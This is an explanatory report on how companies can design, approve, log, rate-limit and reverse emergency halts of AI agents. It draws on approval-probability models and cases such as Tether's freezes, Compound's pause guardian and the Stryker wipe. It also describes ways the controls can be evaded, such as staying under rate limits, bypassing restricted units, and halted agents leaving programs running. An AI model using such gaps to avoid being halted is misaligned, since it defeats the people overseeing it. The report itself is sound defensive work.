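These inputs are illustrative. A company can measure *a* by sending its approvers test requests at random hours and counting how many answer within, say, ten minutes. It has no similar test for *c*, so the figures for wrongful halts are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often such halts will happen.

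The risk of a failed halt is measured per emergency and the risk of a wrongful halt per year, so comparing them requires a guess at how many emergencies there will be each year. With ten a year, requiring two people instead of one prevents about 0.048 possible wrongful halts a year and adds 0.064 failed ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful halt does at least a third more harm than a failed halt. Requiring three people instead of two prevents only about 0.001 more wrongful halts a year and adds roughly half a failed halt, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful halt does over 500 times as much harm.

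Very few suspensions are that lopsided. Deleting the only copy of an important agent might be, but deletion is rarely urgent, so the company would lose little by waiting for a third approver. Two approvers are usually enough for an urgent halt.

### Making people easier to reach

If each of the five people is reachable 90% of the time instead of 80%, the chance of failing to find two falls from 0.67% to about 0.05%. A company worried about slow approvals should therefore pay people to be on call before it considers dropping the requirement for a second approver.

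Average availability can also hide low availability at night. If each person has only a 30% chance of answering at 3 a.m., a halt that needs approval from two of the five will fail more than half the time. A rota that always has two people on duty solves this better than adding more approvers who would also be asleep. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the rooms that house the most sensitive AI systems. If both can approve halts, they can authorise one without waking anyone.

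Adding approvers makes failed halts less likely but gives attackers more targets. With ten people instead of five, a halt that needs two of them almost never fails for lack of approvers, but the chance that two are compromised rises from about 0.1% to 0.43%. Requiring three out of seven looks better than two out of five on both counts, with a 0.003% chance of a possible wrongful halt and a 0.47% chance of a failed one. This advantage largely disappears if the seven people share a weakness.

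### One weakness that all the approvers share

A common cause is a single event or weakness that compromises several supposedly independent approvers at once. If a help desk can reset every approver's login, an attacker who fools one help-desk worker can sign in as any two approvers and give both required approvals.

If *g* is the probability of such an event, the chance that a wrongful halt is possible becomes *g* + (1 − *g*) × *P*<sub>wrongful</sub>. With *g* = 0.005, requiring two people gives about 0.6%, six times the risk without the common cause. A third approver lowers this only to 0.5%, because the attacker can reset the third login as easily as the other two. It also raises the chance of a failed halt to 5.8%. Barring the help desk from resetting these logins would lower the risk far more than adding an approver.

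The hypothetical company with 400 agents has this problem. Five of its accounts can refuse tokens to every agent, and two help-desk supervisors can reset all five. If each supervisor has a 1% chance of being compromised, requiring approval from two of the five accounts leaves a risk of about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the help desk.

Other common causes are harder to remove. All the approvers may report to one manager, use one login service, or be fooled by the same message about an emergency. The company can choose approvers from different departments and give at least one of them a login on a separate system.

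Approvers can also become unreachable at the same time. If the login service fails in one emergency out of a hundred, one halt in a hundred fails no matter how many approvers are awake. A way to halt agents without the login service can fix this.

### A thousand people who can act alone

In 2020, over 1,000 Twitter employees had access to the tools the hackers took over. Suppose each of 1,000 people can act alone and has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, a tenth of the risk in the earlier example. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

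Requiring any two of the thousand to agree would still leave a 26% chance that at least two are compromised. This overstates the danger somewhat, since two workers bribed by different criminals may never find each other. But a two-person rule works much better with a small group than with a whole support department. A large department can still request halts while a few trained people approve them.

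### Voting in industrial shutdown systems

Engineers face the same trade-off when they design the systems that shut down chemical plants and refineries in an emergency. A plant may have several sensors that measure the pressure in a tank, and the designer must decide how many have to show a dangerous reading before the plant shuts down. A needless shutdown, called a spurious trip, interrupts production, and restarting a large plant can be hazardous. But if the plant fails to shut down when it should, it may explode.

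In a "one out of two" arrangement, either of two sensors can stop the plant, which makes a missed shutdown unlikely but a spurious one more likely. "Two out of two" has the opposite effect. Many plants use "two out of three", which tolerates one sensor that wrongly reports danger or safety.

With *c* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.8, a person acting alone could cause a wrongful halt in 1% of years and would be unreachable in 20% of emergencies. Requiring approval from two out of three people would cut these figures to about 0.03% and 10%, but one missed emergency in ten is still far too many. The same rule works better for sensors because they are nearly always working, while people have to sleep. A company that copies it needs more than three people, or needs to keep them on duty.

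Safety engineers also estimate what share of failures will hit several sensors at once, and they may install different types of sensors so that one design fault can't disable them all. Choosing approvers with different managers and login systems serves the same purpose. However, approvers can be bribed, unlike sensors, and a plant usually has a known safe state in which to stop, while an AI agent may not have one halfway through a task.

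### What waiting for signatures cost Tether

Some of the best evidence on the harm caused by delay comes from Tether, which issues USDT, a digital token that tracks the US dollar. Tether can freeze the tokens held at a particular blockchain address, for example at the request of the police. Several people with signing keys must approve a freeze. One submits it to the blockchain, and it takes effect only once enough others have confirmed it. Anyone watching the blockchain, including the person whose tokens are being frozen, can see the submission before the freeze takes effect.

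AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* found that people had moved over $78 million during such delays on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains. It describes one delay of 44 minutes. AMLBot sells tools for screening cryptocurrency payments, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but academic researchers have since found much the same. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied freezes on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They counted 116 cases where the owner of an address moved a substantial part of its balance after a freeze was submitted but before it was executed. These transfers totaled $73.7 million, and the median delay was 5.3 hours.

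The two totals cover different networks and come from different methods, so their closeness is partly chance. But both support the conclusion that the wait for signatures let tens of millions of dollars escape. The academic study's total is about 5% of the $1.4 billion in USDT that the freezes it examined caught.

Faster signatures would have saved only some of the money that got away. According to Wu and colleagues, owners moved about $1.55 billion out of these addresses between roughly one day and 88 days before the freezes took effect. Some of that may have been ordinary business, but where the owners were fleeing, the decision to freeze came too late. The issuer of USDC, a rival token, can freeze an address in a single step, yet 23 of the 123 USDC addresses in the study were already empty when the freeze took effect, a higher share than the 146 of 1,990 for USDT. Single-step freezes can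 therefore also come too late, but the comparison doesn't show that they work worse, because the two companies may pursue different kinds of target.

A median delay of 5.3 hours would be disastrous with some AI agents. One that wrongly deletes 100 files a minute would delete almost 32,000 in that time. The public submission made matters worse for Tether. A company can avoid this problem by keeping halt requests where its agents can't read them. Otherwise, an agent that handles staff email might receive the message asking a colleague to approve the agent's suspension, and any attacker who controls the agent would see it too.

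A halt can also come late even after everyone has approved it. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, the freeze had been waiting on the network for 22 minutes when the owner sent a transfer of 100,000 USDT with a much higher fee. The transfer went through within ten seconds, while the freeze waited over three hours. A command to halt an agent should never queue behind the agent's own work, and whoever gives it should check that the agent has stopped.

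### Halts that one person can impose at once

A company can avoid most of this delay by letting one person halt an agent immediately and asking for the second opinion afterwards. The inventory of powers, graded by reach and reversibility, shows which halts are mild enough for this. The rules could run as follows:

1. One person may suspend a single agent, provided that it can resume without loss.
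2. The system tells the agent's owner and all the approvers at once, with the reason.
3. The suspension expires after a set time unless a second person confirms it.
4. If the second person rejects it, the agent resumes. Someone whose halt has expired or met with a rejection can't halt the same agent alone again for a week, though a colleague can.
5. Halts that already need two people under the normal rules, such as wide or permanent ones, still need both from the start.

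Without the limit on repeated halts, an insider could suspend the same agent again every time the halt expired.

Requiring two approvers in wider emergencies adds little delay, because a large incident usually draws in several staff anyway. When Twitter stopped many verified accounts from tweeting in July 2020, an incident team was at work. Asking a second member to confirm the lockout would probably have added a minute or two.

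Microsoft's advice to stop an agent first during an active threat and notify its owners afterwards fits this procedure, but it doesn't include an expiry. Once an administrator stops a Foundry application, it stays stopped until someone starts it again, so a company that wants halts to expire has to arrange this itself, perhaps with a small program that restarts the agent.

The company also needs to write down what counts as an active threat, or people will apply the term too broadly. Useful examples are an agent deleting data outside its task, sending money to unknown accounts or using someone else's credentials. High spending alone usually doesn't qualify. Microsoft suggests telling the agent's owners and considering a stop only if the costs are critical and the owners don't respond.

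Even a brief halt can do serious harm if someone picks the right moment. Developers of financial software for blockchains discussed this risk in the forum thread *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* The developer who started the thread preferred to require two keyholders to pause a program, with two people always on call, because an attacker could time a pause to hurt a particular party. The developer's colleague wanted any one keyholder to be able to pause it in an emergency. Another participant proposed letting anyone pause but requiring two people to resume.

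The developer's worry applies to AI agents too. A malicious employee could suspend a bidding agent ten minutes before an important auction closes, and the agent would miss the auction even if the halt expired an hour later. The company should require two people to approve halting such an agent around its deadlines. For most agents, a quick response is worth the risk of an unnecessary hour's pause.

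### When nobody confirms the halt

Letting a halt expire automatically protects against an insider who halts an agent out of spite, but if the threat is real and nobody confirms the halt in time, a dangerous agent resumes work without anyone deciding that it should.

Suppose the person on duty halts an agent at 2 a.m. and the halt expires after an hour. If each of the four other approvers has a 30% chance of seeing the request within that hour, there is a 24% chance that none of them will. If the halt lasts until 10 a.m. and each approver has an 80% chance of seeing the request by then, the chance that none of them will falls to 0.16%. The expiry time should depend on how long it takes to reach a second person on the night of the week when that is hardest.

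An attacker might also try to keep the approvers from responding before the deadline, for example by flooding their phones with calls. The system should try several ways to contact people, starting with the approvers and moving on to their managers as the deadline approaches. The person who imposed the halt should not be able to extend it alone, since an insider could then keep the agent stopped indefinitely.

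An agent that can transfer money or delete records could do permanent damage within minutes of resuming, so even a small chance of an automatic restart is too much. If nobody responds to a halt, such an agent should stay stopped while the system alerts increasingly senior people until one of them decides. This gives a malicious employee more power, because a wrongful halt lasts until somebody answers, but it is the better choice if the agent's work can wait, as paying invoices usually can.

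A compromise is to let the agent resume with fewer permissions. It might read records but not change them, or prepare payments for a person to release. The agent's owner and the security team should choose between these arrangements when they deploy the agent, because they won't have the time or detachment to choose well during an attack.

The rule requiring two people to approve a restart after a safety halt should apply only once a second person has confirmed the halt. Until then, the company has only one person's word that there was any danger.

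### Pausing without the power to resume

Entra's sponsors can stop an agent but not restart it. Compound, a service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, has limited one of its emergency roles in the same way. Compound runs on blockchain programs, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to them.

In 2019 Compound began delaying every administrative change by at least two days, according to OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the new code. The delay would give users time to withdraw their money if an administrator turned malicious, but it would also keep honest administrators from quickly containing a serious bug. Compound therefore created a "pause guardian" who could switch off certain functions immediately.

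According to Compound's documentation for this version, the guardian can disable new deposits, borrowing, transfers of deposits and the sale of collateral behind failing loans. The guardian could originally switch these functions back on too, but Compound removed that power. The guardian can't stop users from withdrawing deposits or repaying loans, so even a malicious guardian can't trap anyone's money.

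OpenZeppelin found two weaknesses that apply to any halt authority. A guardian with risky loans could pause the sale of collateral to avoid losses if the market turned against them. A guardian could also have blocked their own replacement by naming somebody else between the two steps of the handover. Compound fixed the second problem by letting only the administrator assign the role. Likewise, nobody who can halt agents should be able to stop a company from revoking that person's authority.

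Because restarting Compound requires a vote, undoing a wrongful pause would take at least a week: a proposal spends two days in review, three in voting and two in a final waiting period. Gauntlet, a company that manages financial risk for such services, notes that other services that copied Compound's design have the same restriction.

Some services separate the power to pause from the power to resume without requiring a vote. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* assigns them to different administrators and treats resuming as more sensitive. Euler gives the power to pause to two outside security-monitoring firms and a group of keyholders at its developer, Euler Labs, but only Euler Labs has the power to resume. The outside monitors may spot an attack while the company's staff are asleep, and a thief who steals the monitors' keys can't use them to resume operations.

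Compound's newer version gives the guardian broader powers. Compound's *Governance* describes one pause command for both the guardian and the voters, which can turn functions off or on and also covers withdrawals. The documentation doesn't repeat the rule that the guardian can't resume paused functions. The guardian is a group of community keyholders rather than one person, which offers some protection in place of that rule.

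Compound used this power in November 2025. Gauntlet had warned that sdeUSD, a token borrowers could use as collateral, was trading at $0.86 while Compound still valued it at $1.06. Borrowers could therefore take out more than their collateral was worth. Changing the lending rules to fix this required a vote and a waiting period, so Gauntlet recommended pausing withdrawals in three markets in the meantime. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* reports that Compound blocked withdrawals and new loans but still let users repay loans and add collateral.

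The warning proved right when deUSD, the token underlying sdeUSD, fell to about three cents on November 6. Withdrawals resumed that day in two of the three markets, roughly a day after the pause. The pause was quick and reversible, as an emergency halt should be, but it wasn't narrow, because it also kept people who had only deposited money from withdrawing it. Some had used Compound through other companies, such as the wallet maker Ledger. Ledger's *Earn* (2025) had told customers to expect the change at 5:50 p.m., but it took effect two hours later.

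A week's wait for permission to resume is hard to justify for AI agents. A company can keep the useful part of Compound's design without the wait by letting the person on duty halt agents and having several colleagues jointly approve a restart.

Emergency authority itself can also expire, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. Compound has a separate guardian who can cancel malicious proposals, and that role was due to end on September 12, 2026. Voters approved Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026), which extended the role to February 28, 2030. A company whose agents change every few months should renew such powers more often, perhaps once a year.

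### The emergency override

Sometimes one person will need to halt many agents but be unable to reach anyone else, perhaps because the login service has failed or attackers have locked out the other approvers. An emergency override, also called break-glass access, is a recorded procedure for acting without the normal approval.

The usual method is to seal a credential where staff can reach it quickly but not secretly. The company could create an account for halting agents and put its hardware key in a numbered, tamper-evident envelope inside a safe. The envelope should also contain printed instructions. The account should work when the normal login service and the office network are down. It should be able to suspend any agent, but not delete agents, assign roles or change the logs. The emergency administrator accounts that guard against a lockout are too powerful for this purpose, and their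 credentials should stay in a different safe.

An override can undo much of the benefit of a two-person rule. If either of two employees can open the safe and use the key alone, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them. With *c* = 0.01 and five people in the group, the chance that someone could wrongfully halt every agent rises from about 0.1% to about 2%.

The company can lower this risk by dividing the credential. A security guard might hold the key to the safe containing the hardware key, while the administrators on the rota know the hardware key's PIN. The guard can check who is asking but can't judge whether a halt is justified, so this falls short of a true two-person rule. Still, an intruder working from another country can't collect the hardware key from the safe. A company whose staff all work from home could give the sealed hardware key to one employee and the PIN to another.

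Any use of the override should immediately alert every approver, the head of security and at least one person outside the department that runs the agents, by phone as well as email. Nobody who can use the override should be able to switch off the alert. Colleagues then learn of a malicious halt within minutes, and they know that someone needs help if the halt is justified.

A wide halt should follow the same confirmation rules as a halt of a single agent. The override lets one person act before a second arrives, but a second person must review the halt as soon as one is available. The reviewer should consider each group of agents separately, since the emergency may justify stopping only some of them.

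The company should review every use of the override, even if nobody complains. Someone who neither used the override nor ordered its use should lead the review, ideally within two working days. The reviewer needs to find out what the user knew at the time, whether they tried to reach a second person, and whether they stopped more agents than the threat required. The company should then replace the credential and seal a new envelope, because whoever opened the old one may have copied its contents or memorised the PIN.

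The review should not punish an honest mistake. An employee who expects to lose their job over an unnecessary halt will hesitate next time, when the agent may really be dangerous. The review can still punish employees who lie about their reason. If staff use the override every month for good reasons, the normal procedure is probably at fault, and the company needs more people on call.

Staff should practise using the override every few months by opening the envelope, halting a test agent and sealing a new credential. Emergency commands can fail because of mundane problems that nobody notices until an emergency. Between October 2021 and February 2024, eight of Tether's freezes failed because the senders had not allowed enough "gas", the fee for running a command on Ethereum.

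## Detecting and reversing a wrongful halt

Some wrongful halts will get past every approval. Twitter restored Donald Trump's account in 11 minutes, but some WebEx accounts stayed down for up to two weeks after Sudhish Ramesh deleted the servers behind them. The harm depends largely on how soon someone notices the halt and whether staff know how to undo it.

### What to record for each halt

NIST requires audit records to establish what happened, when and where, what caused it, how it ended and who was involved. For a halt, the company should record:

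- the initiator and the approver, as named employees as well as accounts, since one person may own two accounts;
- the device and network address each of them used;
- every agent that stopped, and the command that stopped it;
- the stated reason, including the rule that the agent allegedly broke;
- the number of the linked security incident;
- the result, including requests that an approver refused or that failed.

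The list of agents needs care because a command that names one object, such as a blueprint, can stop many.

Microsoft's logs record the creation of an agent identity as "add service principal", a label that also covers ordinary applications, so investigators have to check a separate field to find the events that involve agents. When someone deletes a blueprint, the log attributes the later deletion of each agent to a program called Delete Agent Identities Task. A search for the culprit's name will therefore find the command to delete the blueprint, perhaps days earlier, but none of the agent deletions. The company's own record should link the agent deletions to that command.

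People who can halt agents should not be able to alter the log or switch it off. NIST suggests keeping records on a physically separate system, letting only a few privileged users manage the logging, and writing to media that nobody can overwrite. It also requires an alert when logging fails, which matters because an intruder who can't delete old records may still be able to stop new ones from arriving. The platform should send each record to the separate system within seconds, because copying them once a night may give an intruder most of a day to edit them.

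### Alerts and their innocent explanations

Most unusual halts will turn out to be harmless, so whoever answers an alert needs to know what to rule out first.

| Signal | Likely innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|
| A halt has no open incident | The initiator acted first and has not done the paperwork | Ask for an incident number within 15 minutes |
| One person halts many agents in a short time | Planned maintenance, or a response to a real attack | Look for a maintenance notice, then ring the initiator |
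| An approver acts within hours of the account's creation | A new employee, or a replacement for a locked account | Ask the employee's manager, using the number on file |
| Someone who has given notice halts an agent | They are still on the rota during the handover | Ask why the role has not moved to a colleague |
| Someone changes the approval policy | A correction or a scheduled update | Ring both people who agreed to the change |
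| The log stops receiving records | A network fault or a full disk | Check the agents' status from another system |

The attack on Stryker may have produced two of these signals. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* repeats a BleepingComputer report, based on one unnamed source, that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC. That is an average of more than 400 devices a minute. KQL Search's *Mass Wipe / Retire Device Action* provides a ready-made alert with a default threshold of five devices, which such an attack would have passed almost at once. If the attackers worked at a steady pace, cutting them off after ten minutes would have saved about 94% of the devices.

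A new account is weak evidence by itself, since companies regularly hire administrators, but one that approves 60 halts on its first night is much harder to explain. A sensible rule is to leave a single weak signal until morning and wake somebody when two appear together. A change to the approval policy should be enough to wake somebody, because such changes are rare and hardly ever urgent at night. Each alert should go to at least one person who neither ordered nor approved the action.

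The alert about departing staff needs information from the personnel department. NIST advises companies to restrict access to sensitive personnel information, such as records of misconduct, and to take legal advice before comparing it with logs. For this alert, the company has to share only whether an employee has a leaving date.

### Rate limits

With only an alert in place, halt commands can keep stopping agents until someone responds, whereas a rate limit holds the remaining commands until a person has reviewed them. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes such a limit in the company's device-management software. A customer might set it at ten devices in 20 minutes. Once someone exceeds the limit, the software holds further wipes and deletions but doesn't restore devices already wiped. It emails chosen administrators and waits for one of them to accept or reject each held command.

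Omnissa's instructions do not mention a second person for this review, and several administrator roles can open the review page by default. An intruder with one of those roles might be able to release the held commands. For agents, whoever initiated a held command should never be able to release it.

SOTI's *The Stryker Microsoft Intune Attack*, from another supplier of such software, explains that customers can set limits by role, group or individual user. A support worker who halts one agent a month can have a much lower limit than a security analyst. The limit should count agents rather than commands, because an intruder could otherwise halt 200 staff assistants with one command that disables their blueprint. There should also be a limit over a longer period, say 30 agents a day. Without it, an intruder who halted ten agents every 20 minutes would stay within Omnissa's example limit but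 could halt 400 in about 13 hours.

### Protecting critical agents

An agent that monitors hospital alarms needs more protection than a general limit provides. The company could require two people to approve a halt, one of whom must work on the ward and confirm that a nurse or another system has taken over the monitoring.

Entra lets a company put accounts, devices and security groups in a restricted unit, where only administrators assigned to the unit can change them. Microsoft does not list agent identities among the things a restricted unit can hold, so apparently it can't protect such an agent directly. The company could still put its group of approvers there, so that an administrator from outside the unit can't add a friend to the group.

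A Global Administrator can bypass this protection by taking an account out of the unit, changing it and putting it back, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Launches Restricted Administrative Units in Preview* (2023). The log records these steps, so the company should set an alert for them. The protection also prevents Microsoft's just-in-time access and automated access reviews from working for users and groups inside the unit, so someone has to review their access by hand.

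A protected list can keep a dangerous agent running. An owner who doesn't want an agent interrupted has an incentive to call it critical, and managers may find it hard to refuse if the agent earns a lot of money.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, similarly left up posts by users listed in its cross-check programme, pending further review, after a first reviewer or automated system judged that the posts broke the rules. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* that Meta had selected these users largely for business reasons. Decisions on their posts took more than five days on average, and one took 222 days. According to press reports the Board cites, a famous footballer's posts of intimate images, shared without the other person's consent, had 56 million views before Meta removed them.

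Meta had a real problem, because it was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules each day and even 99% accuracy would mean a million daily mistakes. Depending on the period, the extra review reversed 30% to 90% of the first judgments against listed users. But the Board saw no evidence that Meta tracked whether the reviewed decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

The Board recommended hiding posts with the most serious violations during the extra review. The equivalent for an agent is to immediately remove its most dangerous permissions, such as the power to send payments, while two people decide whether to halt it completely.

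Each agent's protection should also expire. Meta's protections generally lapsed after a year, but those for governments and other civic users had no default end date. People who profit from an agent shouldn't decide whether it belongs on the protected list. The Board asked Meta to give this job to specialised teams free of political and economic influence. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said this change was still in progress.

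A company may want to hide its list from attackers, who could use it to choose targets. Datadog notes that administrators can hide the membership of an Entra administrative unit. Auditors should always be able to see the list, because someone could easily add entries to a secret list as favours.

### From the stolen account to the first restart

Staff should cut off the account that ordered the halt before they restart the agents, because an intruder who still has the account can halt them again. They need to disable the login, end its sessions, revoke its keys and certificates, and check every account it created or promoted. An administrator who turns out to be honest will have lost an hour's access.

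Staff can next find out which agents stopped by comparing the log with each agent's current status and with a copy of the registry from before the halt. Some agents will have stopped although nobody named them in a command. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a form of revocation that also cancels the credentials of sub-agents, which are agents working for another agent. The paper presents this as a strength because the halt does not depend wholly on the agent's cooperation. After a wrongful halt, however, staff have to follow the chain of sub-agents to find everything it stopped.

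*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a halted agent may already have scheduled future actions or started programs that keep running without it. Staff should check for these before restarting the agent, or it and a leftover program might do the same job twice.

Responders should also look for changes the intruder made before the halt. Someone could rewrite an agent's instructions and then halt it along with 59 others, counting on a tired employee to restart them all. Any agent that was already under investigation should stay halted.

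Staff can then restore the agents' credentials, but they should replace any key the intruder could have read. Sponsors can't re-enable an agent, and according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks Microsoft's documentation, they can delete one but not restore it. An owner or administrator therefore has to be available. If the intruder deleted a blueprint, restoring its presence in the tenant is the most urgent job after containing the account, because Entra may delete the blueprint's agents at any moment.

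### Half-finished work

Suppose an agent tells the bank to pay a supplier $4,000, and the halt comes before the bank replies. The agent's records still show the invoice as unpaid. If the agent tries again after the restart, it may pay the supplier twice.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares this blind retry with reconciliation, in which the agent treats the payment as uncertain until it has evidence from the service that handled it. Here, the agent would ask the bank whether it has a payment with the invoice's reference number. The check is much faster if every payment has a unique reference, and retrying is safer if the bank refuses a second payment with the same one.

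Restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, doesn't remove the problem. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five ways in which a genuine checkpoint can cause errors:

- it leaves out part of the agent's internal state;
- its parts come from different moments and don't fit together;
- the outside world has changed since the agent saved it;
- the AI model makes a different choice when it repeats a step;
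- it doesn't record something the agent has already done outside, such as a payment.

The most recent checkpoint may also be the wrong one to restore. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) treats recovery as a choice among saved states, and counts resuming from a state that the company's policy has ruled out as a mistake, even if the agent later finishes its task. After an intrusion, a checkpoint from before the intruder's first login is safer, but the agent will have no memory of what it did after that checkpoint, so staff will have more payments to reconcile.

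If a payment did go out twice, someone has to recover the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a rollback as returning to a checkpoint and taking actions that offset what the agent has done since. An offsetting action can fail, for example if the supplier refuses to return the money. Some of the agent's actions, such as sending a confidential email, have no real remedy.

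When the records are in order, staff should first restart the agents that others depend on. An invoice agent that starts before the agent supplying its exchange rates may stop with an error, or use yesterday's rate and pay the wrong amount. Staff would also be wise to start one agent of each kind and watch it for a few minutes before starting the rest, because sixty agents working through a backlog at once could overload a database, or exceed a spending limit and set off an automatic halt.

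### When the usual approvers are suspects

Two people normally have to agree before an agent restarts after a safety halt. If an intruder used their accounts, or colleagues suspect them of colluding, someone else has to decide whether to restart the agent.

The company should name these reserve approvers in advance. It might choose the head of internal audit and a manager from a department that runs no agents, with advice from an engineer who had no part in the halt. Both approvers should have to agree to a restart. Their accounts should use a separate login system and be able to restart agents but not halt them, so that they give an attacker no new way to halt agents. The emergency override can't reverse a wrongful halt because it can only suspend agents.

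Someone who wants a dangerous agent running again could falsely claim that the people who stopped it were corrupt, so the reserve approvers should ask for evidence that the halt was wrongful. For example, the administrator might confirm in person that they never ordered the halt, and the agent's records might show that it broke no rules. If the evidence is unclear, the approvers can let the agent resume with fewer permissions.

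A company cannot lift every halt on its own. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which compares halting powers in different countries' laws, notes that South Korea's AI law lets an authority order a business to stop or correct certain safety violations. A company that has halted an agent under such an order needs to settle the matter with the authority before restarting it.

### Notice and appeal

The owner should be told about a halt within about a minute, through a channel that the agent can't read. The notice should say when the halt began, why, under which rule, when it expires and whom to contact. It can give a case number instead of the name of whoever ordered the halt, so that a reviewer can find that person but an angry owner can't.

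Notice to the owner should be delayed if they are suspected of using the agent to steal data. A second person should have to approve the delay, which should end after 24 hours unless that person renews it.

Planned halts allow much longer notice. Under Microsoft's inactivity policy, Entra warns an agent's owner 30 days before disabling the agent. Entra Diff reports that administrators can also name other people to receive the warning, which is useful because the owner of a forgotten agent may have left the company.

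An owner who objects should be able to appeal to someone who neither ordered nor approved the halt. The deadline for a decision should depend on how much harm a delay would do. An hour may be right for an agent that bids in auctions, and two working days for one that drafts advertisements. The agent should stay stopped or restricted during the appeal, because otherwise owners could appeal any halt just to get their agents back.

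If the reviewer finds the halt wrongful, the company should restart the agent, explain the decision in writing and correct the agent's record. If the record isn't corrected, risk-scoring software may count the halt against the agent. No category of halt should be exempt from appeal. In mid-2022, users could not appeal around a third of the posts in Meta's cross-check system to the Oversight Board.

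### Sixty agents halted at 02:00

In a hypothetical attack, an intruder uses one administrator's stolen login to run a script that halts 60 invoice-paying agents, one every five seconds, starting at 02:00. Each agent is in the middle of a payment.

Company A lets one person halt any number of agents, keeps its log in the console used to halt them and sends no alerts. Company B holds further halts once an account has halted ten agents within 20 minutes. It keeps its log on a separate system, gives every payment a unique reference and phones the person on duty.

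| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents halted | 60, by 02:05 | 10, within a minute |
| Someone notices | 08:30, when an accountant finds no new payments | 02:06, when the person on duty answers the phone |
| Staff cut off the stolen account | 09:30, after the intruder has halted several agents again | 02:15 |
| Staff have a full list of affected agents | 11:00, from an old copy of the registry, because the intruder deleted the log | 02:20, from the separate log |
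| Staff finish checking payments | 15:00, at four minutes each | 02:50, at three minutes each |
| All agents are working | 15:00 | 03:00, after two people approve the restart |
| Time to detection | 6.5 hours | 6 minutes |
| Time to restoration | 13 hours | 1 hour |
| Work lost | 780 agent-hours | 10 agent-hours |

The times are invented, but they show what each control contributes. If Company A added only the alert, all 60 agents would still stop. Staff working at the same pace would finish at 08:36, and the company would lose about 400 agent-hours. If it added only the rate limit, ten agents would stop and nobody would notice until 08:30, but the company would lose less than 100 agent-hours. The limit saves more because it keeps 50 agents working while everyone is asleep.

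The limit also delays justified halts. If the 60 agents had actually been compromised, an honest administrator would have halted ten and then waited about six minutes for the person on duty to release the other 50 commands. That delay is acceptable for agents that pay invoices, provided that someone always answers the phone.

### Drills, trial requests and audits

A company needs drills to learn how quickly it can detect and reverse a wrongful halt. TrustedSec's guide to securing Intune pairs each control with a test to confirm that it works, and controls on halts should be tested too. Twice a year, an employee could play the intruder, using an account that can halt only test agents, without the people on duty knowing the hour in advance. One test agent should have a payment to a dummy bank account that may or may not have gone through, to test whether staff check before they retry it. In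 some drills, the usual approvers should play suspects so that the reserve approvers get practice too.

The trial requests that approvers ought to refuse should be flawed in different ways. One might name the wrong agent, another might cite a rule that doesn't apply, and another might come from someone who has changed jobs. Approvers should know that the trials exist but not when to expect them.

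A few trials are only weak evidence that approvers will refuse improper requests. If they refuse all of 20 independent trial requests, the true share they would wrongly approve could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. After 60 refusals in a row, this upper limit falls to about 5%. A small company may need a few years to run that many trials, and should be cautious about its results until then.

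Access reviews should start from the inventory of halting powers, because a list of job titles will miss help-desk staff and programs with indirect control. For each power, the reviewer asks who can use it, whether they have used it since the last review, and whether their work still requires it. Nobody should review their own access. Reviewers can also check the protected list at the same time and remove agents that no longer need to be on it.

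An auditor should ask for the following measures:

- the number of people who can halt all agents alone, directly or indirectly;
- the median and longest times from a wrongful halt to its detection, and from detection to full restoration;
- the share of trial requests that approvers refused, and how many trials there were;
- the share of halts that a reviewer later found wrongful;
- the number of justified halts that came too late, and why;
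- the number of protected agents, how long each has had protection and who approved it;
- the number of times staff used the emergency override, and how many of those uses someone reviewed.

The auditor should test the figures against the records. UpGuard's *AU-3* recommends pulling a sample of log entries and checking that every field is complete. It also recommends distrusting a supplier who claims to log everything but can't describe the fields.

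The share of halts found wrongful is easy to misread. Reviewers who hear only owners' appeals will miss wrongful halts that nobody contested. A better method is to have an independent reviewer examine a random sample of all halts, along with some cases where staff considered a halt and decided against it. A company with no wrongful halts may have excellent controls, or its staff may be too afraid of making a mistake to halt anything.
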